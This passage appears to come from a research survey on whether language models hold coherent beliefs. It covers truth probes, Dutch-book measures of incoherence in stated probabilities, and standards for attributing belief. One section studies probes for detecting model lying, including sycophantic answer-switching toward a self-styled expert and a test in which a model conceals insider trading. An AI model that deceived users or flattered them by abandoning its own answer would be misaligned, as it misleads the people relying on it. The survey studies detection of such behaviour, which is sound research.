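Probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering. On multiple-choice exam questions, Bao and colleagues' probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. Putting some wrongly answered examples in the prompt made almost no difference. They also sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and kept those that a probe gave a credence above 0.5. This raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, keeping about 93% of the correct ones but removing only a little over a third of the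 wrong ones.

### Which kinds of truth and lying share a direction?

A probe that is consistent about facts might still fail on other kinds of statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behavior. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They also worked on some existing tests of deception, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading.

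They failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on each. The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user who claimed expertise had stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, and compared these cases with ones where the model kept its own answer. Some switches may not have been lies, since a model could reasonably give weight to an expert's opinion.

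In the second kind, an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person comes before true and false statements. A true statement then counts as a lie, because it goes against what the user asked for. A probe that tracked literal truth should have an AUROC near 0 on this test, and one that tracked whether the model was following the user's expectations should have one near 1. The score was 0.55, which fits neither. A probe trained on these inverted examples had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order.

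A single probe trained on labelled examples of every kind of truth and lying tested did about as well as the best specialized probes. The paper concludes that general and specialized truth directions coexist, and that training on one kind of example tends to find a mixture of them. It also reports several general directions at right angles to one another, each fairly accurate on every kind.

There are many useful directions to combine, but averaging probes for the five kinds of truth probably wouldn't detect sycophantic lies, because each probe is close to chance on them. The general probe needed labelled examples of such lies. Chat training seems to make probes for other kinds of truth worse at detecting them. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after it.

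### Correct ranking without coherent credences

Most of these studies measure AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives a true statement a credence of 0.9 and its false negation 0.6. It ranks them correctly, but the two credences sum to 1.5 instead of 1. A probe could also give 0.7 to "it will be warm" and 0.8 to "it will be warm and rainy". If both statements are true and every false statement gets less than 0.5, the probe's AUROC is perfect, but its credences are incoherent because "warm and rainy" can't be more likely than "warm".

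*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied a truth probe trained on plain text to text in a chat format. The probe's direction still worked, but its offset $b$ was no longer right, so the paper reports differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. For example, if a statement and its negation have scores of 1 and −1 before the sigmoid, their credences are 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to one. If a change of format adds 1 to both scores, the statement still ranks above its negation, but the credences become 0.88 and 0.50, which sum to 1.38.

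Good calibration doesn't guarantee consistency either. In a large set of statements and their negations, exactly half are true, so a calibrated probe's average credence is 0.5, and the two credences in a pair sum to one on average. But individual pairs can still be inconsistent. For example, one pair could have credences of 0.9 and 0.6, which sum to 1.5, while another has 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5. Bao and colleagues measured calibration on question answering but did not report whether the credences in related statements were consistent.

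The reverse also happens, as the negation detector that Levinstein and Herrmann found shows. Transfer and coherence therefore need separate tests.

### Direct tests of consistency

Zhu and colleagues used their dice questions to test whether the credences in an event and its complement sum to 1. For their overfit linear probe, the sum was off by 0.85 on average on new questions, while two credences chosen at random between 0 and 1 would be off by 0.33 on average. The probe must usually have given both events a high credence or both a low one, much as if the words "other than" were missing. CCS probes often did the same in the 2023 follow-up. However, each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers and there were only 3,456 training questions, so the linear probe's failure may be due more to the amount of training data than to the hidden states.

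In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of consistency by measuring how a probe's credence in a hypothesis changes when a related premise comes before it. In one of their examples, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" describes a picture that the model isn't given, and the hypothesis is "The children are wet". They labelled the premise in the text as either correct or incorrect. They ran the same test on school science questions.

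These are the average credences in hypotheses that follow from the premise, read from Llama 2 7B with logistic regression:

| Data | Premises in the probe's training data? | No premise | Premise affirmed | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | No | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Science questions | Yes | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Pictures | No | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pictures | Yes | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

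Affirming a premise raised the credence, as it should, but so did denying it in every row, when a denial should lower the credence or leave it unchanged. The rise after a denial may be reasonable for science questions, since the model may represent the premise as true despite the denial. Even for pictures, a denied description might give some information about what the picture shows. But a denial should not raise the credence more than an affirmation does, as it did in the third row.

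Irrelevant text also had a large effect. When the probe's training data had no premises, random letters in place of a science premise typically changed the credence about as much as the real premise did. When the training data included premises, random letters had about half the effect of the real premise. The larger Llama 2 13B was not consistently better.

One experiment suggests that the model uses these directions when it draws inferences. Schouten and colleagues moved Llama 2 13B's hidden states for an affirmed premise toward "false" along a probe's direction. Credence in hypotheses that followed from the premise fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and credence in hypotheses that contradicted it rose.

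Schouten and colleagues measured how a credence changes when the context changes. This still doesn't test whether credences are coherent in the sense used for merging them, which requires that if one statement implies another, the second has at least as much credence as the first. They also calculated each credence by averaging the readings for "correct" and "incorrect", as CCS does. This forces the two credences to sum to one and hides any case where the original readings didn't.

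*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests updating more precisely. It uses linear probes to read three quantities from fine-tuned models: the prior (the probability before new evidence), the likelihood (how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis) and the posterior (the probability after the evidence). Bayes' rule requires the posterior to be proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The readings were consistent with this rule and didn't depend on the order of the evidence. But the probes were trained to predict the probabilities of an ideal assistant that follows Bayes' rule, so readings from a probe that fits those probabilities well will be consistent partly for that reason.

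The studies test different things:

| Study | Relation between statements | Measure | Direct test of consistency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann, labelled probes | Negation | Accuracy | No |
| Levinstein and Herrmann, CCS | Negation | Sums and accuracy | Yes |
| Bao and colleagues | Negation, "and", "or" | AUROC | No |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | Negation, "and", counting | AUROC | No |
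| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Different kinds of truth and lying | Mainly AUROC | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | An event and its complement | Sums and accuracy | Yes |
| Schouten and colleagues | A premise and a hypothesis | Change in credence | Yes, for updating |
| *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* | Prior, likelihood and posterior | Agreement with Bayes' rule | Yes, for updating |

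None of these papers reports whether a probe gives "A and B" no more credence than A, or whether its credence in A plus its credence in B equals its credence in "A and B" plus its credence in "A or B". Bao and colleagues had statements of all these kinds, so these checks would need little new data.

Dies and colleagues consider larger sets of statements. They train a probe at each layer to classify statements as true, false or neither, and count a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the probe classifies it as true, even if the statement is false. To measure how stable each belief is, they pair it with every other statement that the probe doesn't classify as false. Stability is different from coherence, and each reading comes from a single probe.

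The studies in the table don't test a combined prediction from many probes either. Hess and Levine's method makes credences coherent when it merges them, so the merged credences would pass a check against the rules used to merge them even if the original readings were inconsistent. A researcher could instead merge the readings for "A" and "B" separately from those for "A and B", then check whether the results are consistent with each other.

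## How coherent are the probabilities models state across related questions?

Most people who use a commercial model can't see its hidden states, but anyone can ask it for a probability. Stated probabilities are therefore the most direct weak predictors for such models. They are also the baseline for internal readings, since a probe is of little use for estimating beliefs if it does no better than asking. Internal readings don't always do better, as the autoencoder's accuracy on dice questions showed. They aren't necessarily coherent either. Dies and colleagues used probes to read calibrated probabilities and found little exact coherence among them, by their formal standard.

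Checking whether stated probabilities are coherent requires only a set of logically related questions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' answers often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a benchmark from such rules, including those for negation, paraphrase, "and" and "or".

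### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

Checking rules one at a time can miss a conflict that involves many answers at once. Andrews and Sarkar use a single number that covers every rule, the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's stated probabilities:

$$\text{profit}(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{\omega} \; \sum_i b_i\,(\omega_i - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. In each possible world $\omega$, $\omega_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor picks the stakes that give the best result in the worst world. Total stakes are limited because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

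This profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, if distance means the largest change to any single probability:

$$\text{profit}(p) = \min_{q \text{ coherent}} \; \max_i |q_i - p_i|$$

Suppose some coherent set $q$ differs from the stated probabilities $p$ by at most $d$ on every event. If $q$ gave the true probabilities, the bettor's expected profit would be the sum of $b_i(q_i - p_i)$, which is at most $d$ because the stakes $b_i$ add up to at most one. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it is also at most $d$. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the best bets guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such $d$.

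In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecast a stock's next-day return in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range and sell a third of a unit on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011. The nearest coherent set raises the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowers the third by the same amount.

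The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 returns, and the three answers are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model probably counted how many past returns fell in each range and miscounted by two. If so, the inconsistency is a counting error rather than a conflict between beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar say their measure describes a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

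Andrews and Sarkar picked 100 combinations of a stock and a date from late 2025. They gave each model the stock's 60 previous daily returns without naming the company. The next day's return could fall below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. These four ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate conversation, as if the questions came from different users.

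They made 365,100 queries to 15 models, and about 95% of the queries went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They chose it for the detailed experiments partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early tests. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit of the 15, at 0.002 per unit staked, and its profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at 0.199. Making its answers coherent would mean changing at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 0.2 on a typical stock-day. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't explain even the lowest average.

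The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, presumably because nobody can predict the next day's return very well. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Generally better models might do better on both, so this doesn't show that making a given model more coherent would make it more accurate. The accuracy ranking is also uncertain, because some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

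Incoherence rose when the questions had more logical connections. In one experiment, the researchers asked about two stocks, first separately and then together, for example whether both would fall by more than one standard deviation. Including the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024. Some increase was likely, since adding events can never lower the profit, so the researchers also held the number of events at eight. They compared sets in which four joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events with sets in which they didn't. The profit was 0.001 higher when the events added up, and 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks. The same errors break more rules when more rules apply, so the higher profit doesn't necessarily mean the models reasoned worse about the connected events.

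Irrelevant text had a larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person asking for the forecast, and some notes raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. An expression of optimism and an uninformed hunch that "the probability is around 70%" raised it most. The hunch could pull every answer toward 0.7, including those for an event and its complement. But a remark about having had coffee that morning, which contains no number, also raised incoherence.

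Relevant information didn't reliably make the model's answers more coherent either. Telling it how many past returns fell in each range helped, which fits the idea that it sometimes miscounts. Instructing it to count the returns itself and then apply its judgement made its answers much less coherent, and so did adding a news headline about the company.

### Yes/no and multiple-choice questions

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked about 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it or do neither. In separate requests, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, whether it was one of the other two, and which of the three it was. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. They read Qwen in two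 ways, from its word probabilities for "yes" and "no" and from the probabilities it stated. The table compares the answers to "is it X?" and "is it not X?", which should sum to one:

| Reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 32 of 480 |
| Qwen, word probabilities | 0.293 | 0.74 | 200 of 480 |
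| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 1.05 | 57 of 480 |

Qwen's word probabilities favored "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs, while its stated probabilities leaned toward accepting both. The incoherence therefore comes partly from the method used to read the model, and averaging the two readings would cancel some of the bias.

Jev's errors show why a negation check isn't enough. On average, it gave single labels a probability of 0.380, but coherent probabilities for the three labels must average 1/3. This excess of 0.047 is added once in a negation pair and three times in the sum of all three labels, which came to 1.14 instead of 1. CCS checks only negation, so it would miss much of an error like this.

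Asking Jev to choose among the three labels makes its probabilities sum to one. But these probabilities differed by 0.09 on average from the ones it gave when asked a yes/no question about each label, and rescaling the yes/no probabilities to sum to one didn't reduce the difference. Some of the difference may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. "Not X" and "Y or Z" mean the same thing here, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.06, about as much as its negation error.

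A model's answers to related multiple-choice questions can also conflict. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, had Jev and a small open decision model, Laya, classify 2,500 texts, such as customer requests, using broad categories in one question and specific labels in another. The probability of a broad category should equal the total probability of the labels within it. Depending on the dataset, making the two sets of answers agree would require moving 22% to 35% of Jev's probability between categories, and 42% to 69% of Laya's.

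Joy then asked about the labels within each category and multiplied each label's probability by its category's probability, which gave a second estimate for every specific label. On one dataset, using this estimate instead of the direct answer lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points but raised Laya's by 21.3.

### Questions that take two steps

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used questions that combine two facts, such as who is married to the director of a certain film. They measured a model's confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. They compared its confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, after telling it the correct answer to the first. This should be easier, so they expected confidence to be at least as high, but for a reasoning model from the Qwen family it was lower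 31% of the time.

When the model rated its own answers, it violated this rule far less often, with rates as low as 4.9%. This is weak evidence of coherence, because its stated confidence was nearly always close to 1, and numbers that are all close to 1 can hardly violate the rule. When the model gave several different answers to the same factual question, its stated confidences in them added up to about 6 on average instead of 1. Agreement among samples also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's own ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.60 or less.

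The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence, because a coherent model can fail this test. Suppose a model is 95% sure that Ann directed a film and knows whom she married. It will be about 95% confident in its answer to the full question. But if Carl actually directed the film, the second step is about Carl's marriage, and a model that knows nothing about that will be much less confident in its answer. Its credences don't conflict, even though it was wrong about the director. Matta and colleagues also test whether confidence in the full answer equals the product of the confidences in the two steps. The average discrepancy was 0.26, but this test has the same weakness, because it uses the model's confidence in the correct director rather than in the one it had in mind. Sampling error also inflates both results, since a frequency based on 16 samples can easily be off by 0.1.

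### What averaging can and can't remove

Stated probabilities can be incoherent because each answer is partly random, or because the answers conflict in the same way every time. As with other readings, averaging reduces only the random part. If the sum of the probabilities of an event and its complement is off by a fixed amount $b$ plus random noise with variance $v$, its expected squared error after averaging $k$ independent runs is

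$$b^2 + \frac{v}{k}$$

In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so there was little noise to remove, and averaging the runs reduced the profit only modestly. (Averaging can't increase the profit, because the coherent sets of probabilities form a convex shape.) For Jev, too, noise alone would have produced a negation error of only about 0.013. The actual error was 0.064, and averaging two runs lowered it only to 0.063.

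Forecasts that rely on web searches seem to be noisier. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1, squared violations of the rules about sums fell by 42%. Averaging ten runs should remove nine tenths of the noise, so the formula implies that about 46% of the original squared violation was random and the other 54% was the same in every run. Averaging also led to a 53% drop in violations of the rule that an event can't be more probable than one it implies.

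Asking in different words might remove inconsistencies that come from one particular wording. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on seven recent models using the law of total probability. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a factory will close, and the model has to judge from their track records how reliable they are. The correct probability that one newspaper is careful is 0.258. The factory closes with probability 0.114 if that newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be

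$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. The gap, $r$, is the difference in log-odds between a model's direct answer and the answer that its other probabilities imply. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and split the gaps into two parts. The variance between wordings, $\sigma^2$, measures instability. The persistent part comes from each item's average gap across wordings, $\bar r$, after correcting for the noise that remains in an average of three:

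$$\text{persistent}^2 = \text{mean}(\bar r^2) - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

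For probabilities near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent part is a root mean square, so a few large gaps can make it bigger than the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek.

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but averaging over wordings should help GLM more, because its gaps mostly scatter around zero. This comparison is tentative because Potash had only 83 cases with three wordings, and the 95% intervals for the part of the gap that persists across wordings overlap (0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini, 0 to 0.25 for GLM). The persistent gaps also varied a lot between items, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct them.

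Larger gaps between the direct and indirect estimates went with larger errors in every model (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly inevitable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be right, but the gap can still help flag unreliable answers. Switching to the indirect estimate wouldn't reliably fix them, because it was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of all cases, depending on the model.

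### One conversation or many

Asking related questions together can remove most of the incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one query, the profit a bettor could guarantee against GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, saw a similar effect with three models on real forecasting questions, such as whether a film will get a rating of at least 95%. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and rule. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4. They conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but don't keep a common set of beliefs across conversations.

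Asking related questions in one conversation helps produce consistent forecasts, but it is less useful for finding out a model's beliefs because the model can make later answers fit earlier ones. After giving an event a probability of 0.7, it can calculate 0.3 for the complement by subtraction, even if it would have given 0.5 when asked about the complement alone. The two answers are then coherent even if the first is inaccurate. Asking the questions in separate conversations is a harder test of coherence because the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

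Probabilities can also shift when a model sees its own earlier answers to the same question. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer added to the text before the next. They recorded the word probabilities of the options at every step. A coherent forecaster can't expect its own credence to move in a particular direction, since it should then have moved already. If $\theta_n$ stands for the probabilities after $n$ answers, this condition, called the martingale property, is

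$$E[\theta_{n+k} \mid \text{the first } n \text{ answers}] = \theta_n$$

Llama 3.1 8B violated it. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. The averages are over many runs, so random sampling doesn't explain the drift.

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, called answer seeding, samples a few answers in the ordinary way and puts them in the prompt before the repeated answers begin. The second trains the model further so that its early probabilities match its own later ones. Both reduced the drift, and using them together worked best. These are the results for Llama on a test of common-sense knowledge, with calibration error in percentage points:

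| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78.0 | 10.7 |
| Repeated answers | 50.0 | 12.7 |
| Repeated answers with five seeds | 78.0 | 19.7 |
| Further training and five seeds | 77.0 | 6.7 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the probabilities settle on the model's true belief. The second row makes this doubtful, because without seeds the repeated answers settled on a distribution that was right far less often than a single ordinary answer. Seeding restored the accuracy but worsened calibration on this test, while improving it on another. Further training combined with seeding gave better calibration than asking once on all three tests. But the training target is the model's own later probabilities, not correct answers, so training can stabilize a mistaken belief as easily as a correct one.

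## When does a combined reading deserve to be called a belief?

A researcher can merge many readings into one coherent number without showing that the number describes anything the model believes. Hess and Levine suggested that we might call something a belief when many probes agree, but probes can also agree because they all detect the same irrelevant feature. Philosophers usually expect more than agreement, above all that a belief helps determine what its holder does.

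### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model represents a belief. The two philosophers had earlier found that probes failed badly on negation, and the standards are partly a response to that failure. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree:

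| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | The readings roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, cover combinations of statements, and don't change with rewording |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the model works across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it works out what to write |

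Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people believe many false things. They argue that the point of attributing beliefs to a model is to explain why it does so well, and that only true beliefs can explain this. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about those. The speaker can still be wrong about less obvious matters, such as monetary policy.

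Researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe that tracks one of these properties instead of truth would pass the test but go wrong on the disputed questions where a reading would be most useful.

Uniformity matters because a method that works the same way on cities, numbers and job applicants is more likely to work on a new subject. If "true" lies in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, the representation isn't uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and what satisfies it can change as methods improve. A combination of probes from 40 layers could therefore qualify if one fixed rule for merging them worked on every subject. If the model instead tracks truth differently for each subject, they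 would say it has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher changes the representation and checks whether the output changes. In one example, a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If moving the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation. The test is harder to apply in general because a model's actions also depend on its aims. True beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform someone or deceive them.

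### Why coherence is not enough

Researchers can check coherence even on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many other properties are also coherent, including being true in some imagined world and being believed by most Westerners. Like Farquhar and colleagues, they expect this problem to remain even if researchers test a wider range of logical combinations.

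The example about Westerners needs a small correction. Suppose one person believes it will be warm and rainy, a second believes only that it will be warm, and a third believes only that it will be rainy. Two of the three believe "warm" and two believe "rainy", but only one believes "warm and rainy". If each claim scores 1 when the majority believes it and 0 otherwise, "warm" and "rainy" score 1 but "warm and rainy" scores 0, which is incoherent. A probe that tracked majority opinion could therefore fail a test of whether it treats "and" consistently.

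The same argument applies to average opinion. Coherent sets of credences form a convex set, so if each person's credences are coherent, their average is too. No test of coherence could therefore distinguish a probe for average Western opinion from a probe for the model's own view. In the experiments with salient features, unsupervised probes picked up the opinion of a character named Alice, which suggests that this is a practical danger.

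When merging guarantees coherence, that coherence does not count as evidence that the merged reading is a belief. Even if the original readings have a low incoherence score, the other three standards must still be met.

### Do the laws of probability apply to language models?

A more basic doubt about using coherence as a guide is why a language model should be coherent at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask this in *Are Language Models Rational?* They consider whether language models are like toasters, which aren't irrational because the standards of rationality don't apply to them.

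Their argument begins with the idea that beliefs aim at truth. It is a mistake to believe falsely that you are a head chef, but not to imagine it. The internal states of a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, aim instead at predicting the next token. A false but simple picture of the world might even serve that aim better than a true one. The states could therefore represent the world without being beliefs.

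The training text is full of contradictions, so a model that learns it well may have contradictory internal states. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so they have a reason to be coherent that a pretrained model lacks.

Hofweber and colleagues make an exception for models trained further to be truthful. This training can give a model's internal states truth as an aim, and the accuracy argument for coherence then applies. They admit that the link to truth may be indirect, because human raters reward what they believe to be true. Such training could teach a model to track its raters' beliefs, which is close to the worry about Western opinion.

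On this view, several of the methods for extracting beliefs were tested on models that have no beliefs. Wen and colleagues searched for labels with pretrained models, and Canavan and colleagues ran their tests on models without chat training. Their methods could still find the truth, because a pretrained model may represent it to help predict text. But incoherent readings from such a model wouldn't show that it was irrational.

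The other doubt is whether a model has credences at all, since its word probabilities are not degrees of belief in statements. Hofweber and colleagues suggest asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and comparing the probability of agreeing with the probability of disagreeing:

$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{agree}) + P(\text{disagree})}$$

Here $P(\text{agree})$ is the total probability of replies such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". If a model agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.15 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. The formula doesn't force the credences in a statement and its negation to sum to one, so it can reveal incoherence.

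The definition makes one kind of reading correct by stipulation, which can give strange results. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen's word probabilities often favored "no" for both a statement and its negation. The definition implies that Qwen disbelieved both, but a general bias toward the word "no" seems at least as likely. Hofweber and colleagues also say that their account covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it doesn't work for a model that can lie.

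### Beliefs as the best explanation of actions

Interpretationism avoids some of these difficulties by starting from what a system does. On this view, a system has a set of beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and acts rationally. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, starts from this definition, which comes from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The view doesn't require any particular kind of hidden state, and it allows for some inconsistency, since people have beliefs and are often inconsistent.

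Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behavior alone would reveal stable beliefs in language models. To learn whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, one can ask them to bet on one and offer a dollar if they are right. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Language models at the time could also do little besides write text.

Smolin and Wilder make up for the missing preferences by stating the aim in the prompt, for example that missing a case of kidney disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. They then ask whether a single number per case can explain a model's answers to many different prompts. Their method also combines weak predictors, but it uses only the model's outputs.

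### Fitting one belief to sixteen answers

The test covers three subjects with 500 cases each. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it reads about a social-science experiment and predicts which of two conditions had the higher average result.

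For every case, the model answers 16 prompts. Three ask how likely the event is, as a number, as one of five ranges, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a yes/no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gives no further instructions, and the other 12 state the same four decision rules in three ways:

| Framing | Example | When to say yes |
|---|---|---|
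| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% | Above 20% |
| Costs | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as a needless test | Above 20% |
| Bet | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | Above 20% |

If $z$ is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when $4z > 1 - z$, or $z > 0.2$. Someone who cares only about the expected result should therefore give the same answer in all three framings.

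The statistical model works as follows:

1. Each case has one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the latent belief.
2. The probability that the language model states varies randomly around $z$. This ties $z$ to the ordinary probability scale.
3. The chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ rises with $z$ along an S-shaped curve.
4. Once $z$ is fixed, the 16 answers are independent of one another, so $z$ has to explain everything they have in common.

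The curve in step 3 has the formula

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}_j) = a_j + b_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad b_j > 0$$

where the logit of a probability is its log-odds. The number $a_j$ helps set the point at which the model becomes more likely to say yes than no, and $b_j$ sets how sharply it switches. Suppose the switch comes at 0.2 and $b_j$ is 2. The chance of a "yes" is then 17% when $z$ is 0.1, 50% when it is 0.2 and 75% when it is 0.3. With a $b_j$ of 10, the chance would be close to 0 at 0.1 and over 99% at 0.3.

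The monotonicity condition requires $b_j$ to be positive, so a stronger belief that a patient is ill can never make the model less likely to recommend a test. Without some such condition, finding a number that predicts the answers would prove little, because the number could simply have a different value for each of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers to thirteen yes/no decisions. If the switches are sharp and the condition holds, the decisions can only change from no to yes, in a fixed order, as $z$ rises. Only 14 patterns are then possible, so $z$ has to work like a degree of belief.

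Smolin and Wilder fit the curves on one set of cases. For each new case, they infer $z$ from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three likelihood judgements, and the judgements from the decisions. The predictions were good for capable models, with a concordance (AUROC extended to answers with more than two options) between 0.8 and 0.95, and they accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference, so one number seems to capture nearly everything that this kind of statistical model could capture.

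The predictions also carried over to new situations. To test this, the researchers replaced the separate curves with a shared one that depends on the distance between the belief and the instructed threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)]$$

They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They then repeated the test on new subjects, and on a new framing and a new subject together. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Someone who had seen such a model decide on bets about werewolves could therefore predict how it would apply a threshold to kidney patients. Weaker models were much less predictable outside the conditions used for fitting.

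Good prediction across different tasks is stronger evidence for a belief than good prediction within one task. A method that had only memorized how a model responds to one kind of prompt would probably fail on another.

Using 16 prompts added little for the best models. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on the stated probability alone with predictions based on all the other answers, counting only the concordance above 0.5, the level of guessing. For example, if the other answers together gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. The best models scored over 90% on this measure, and weak models scored lower.

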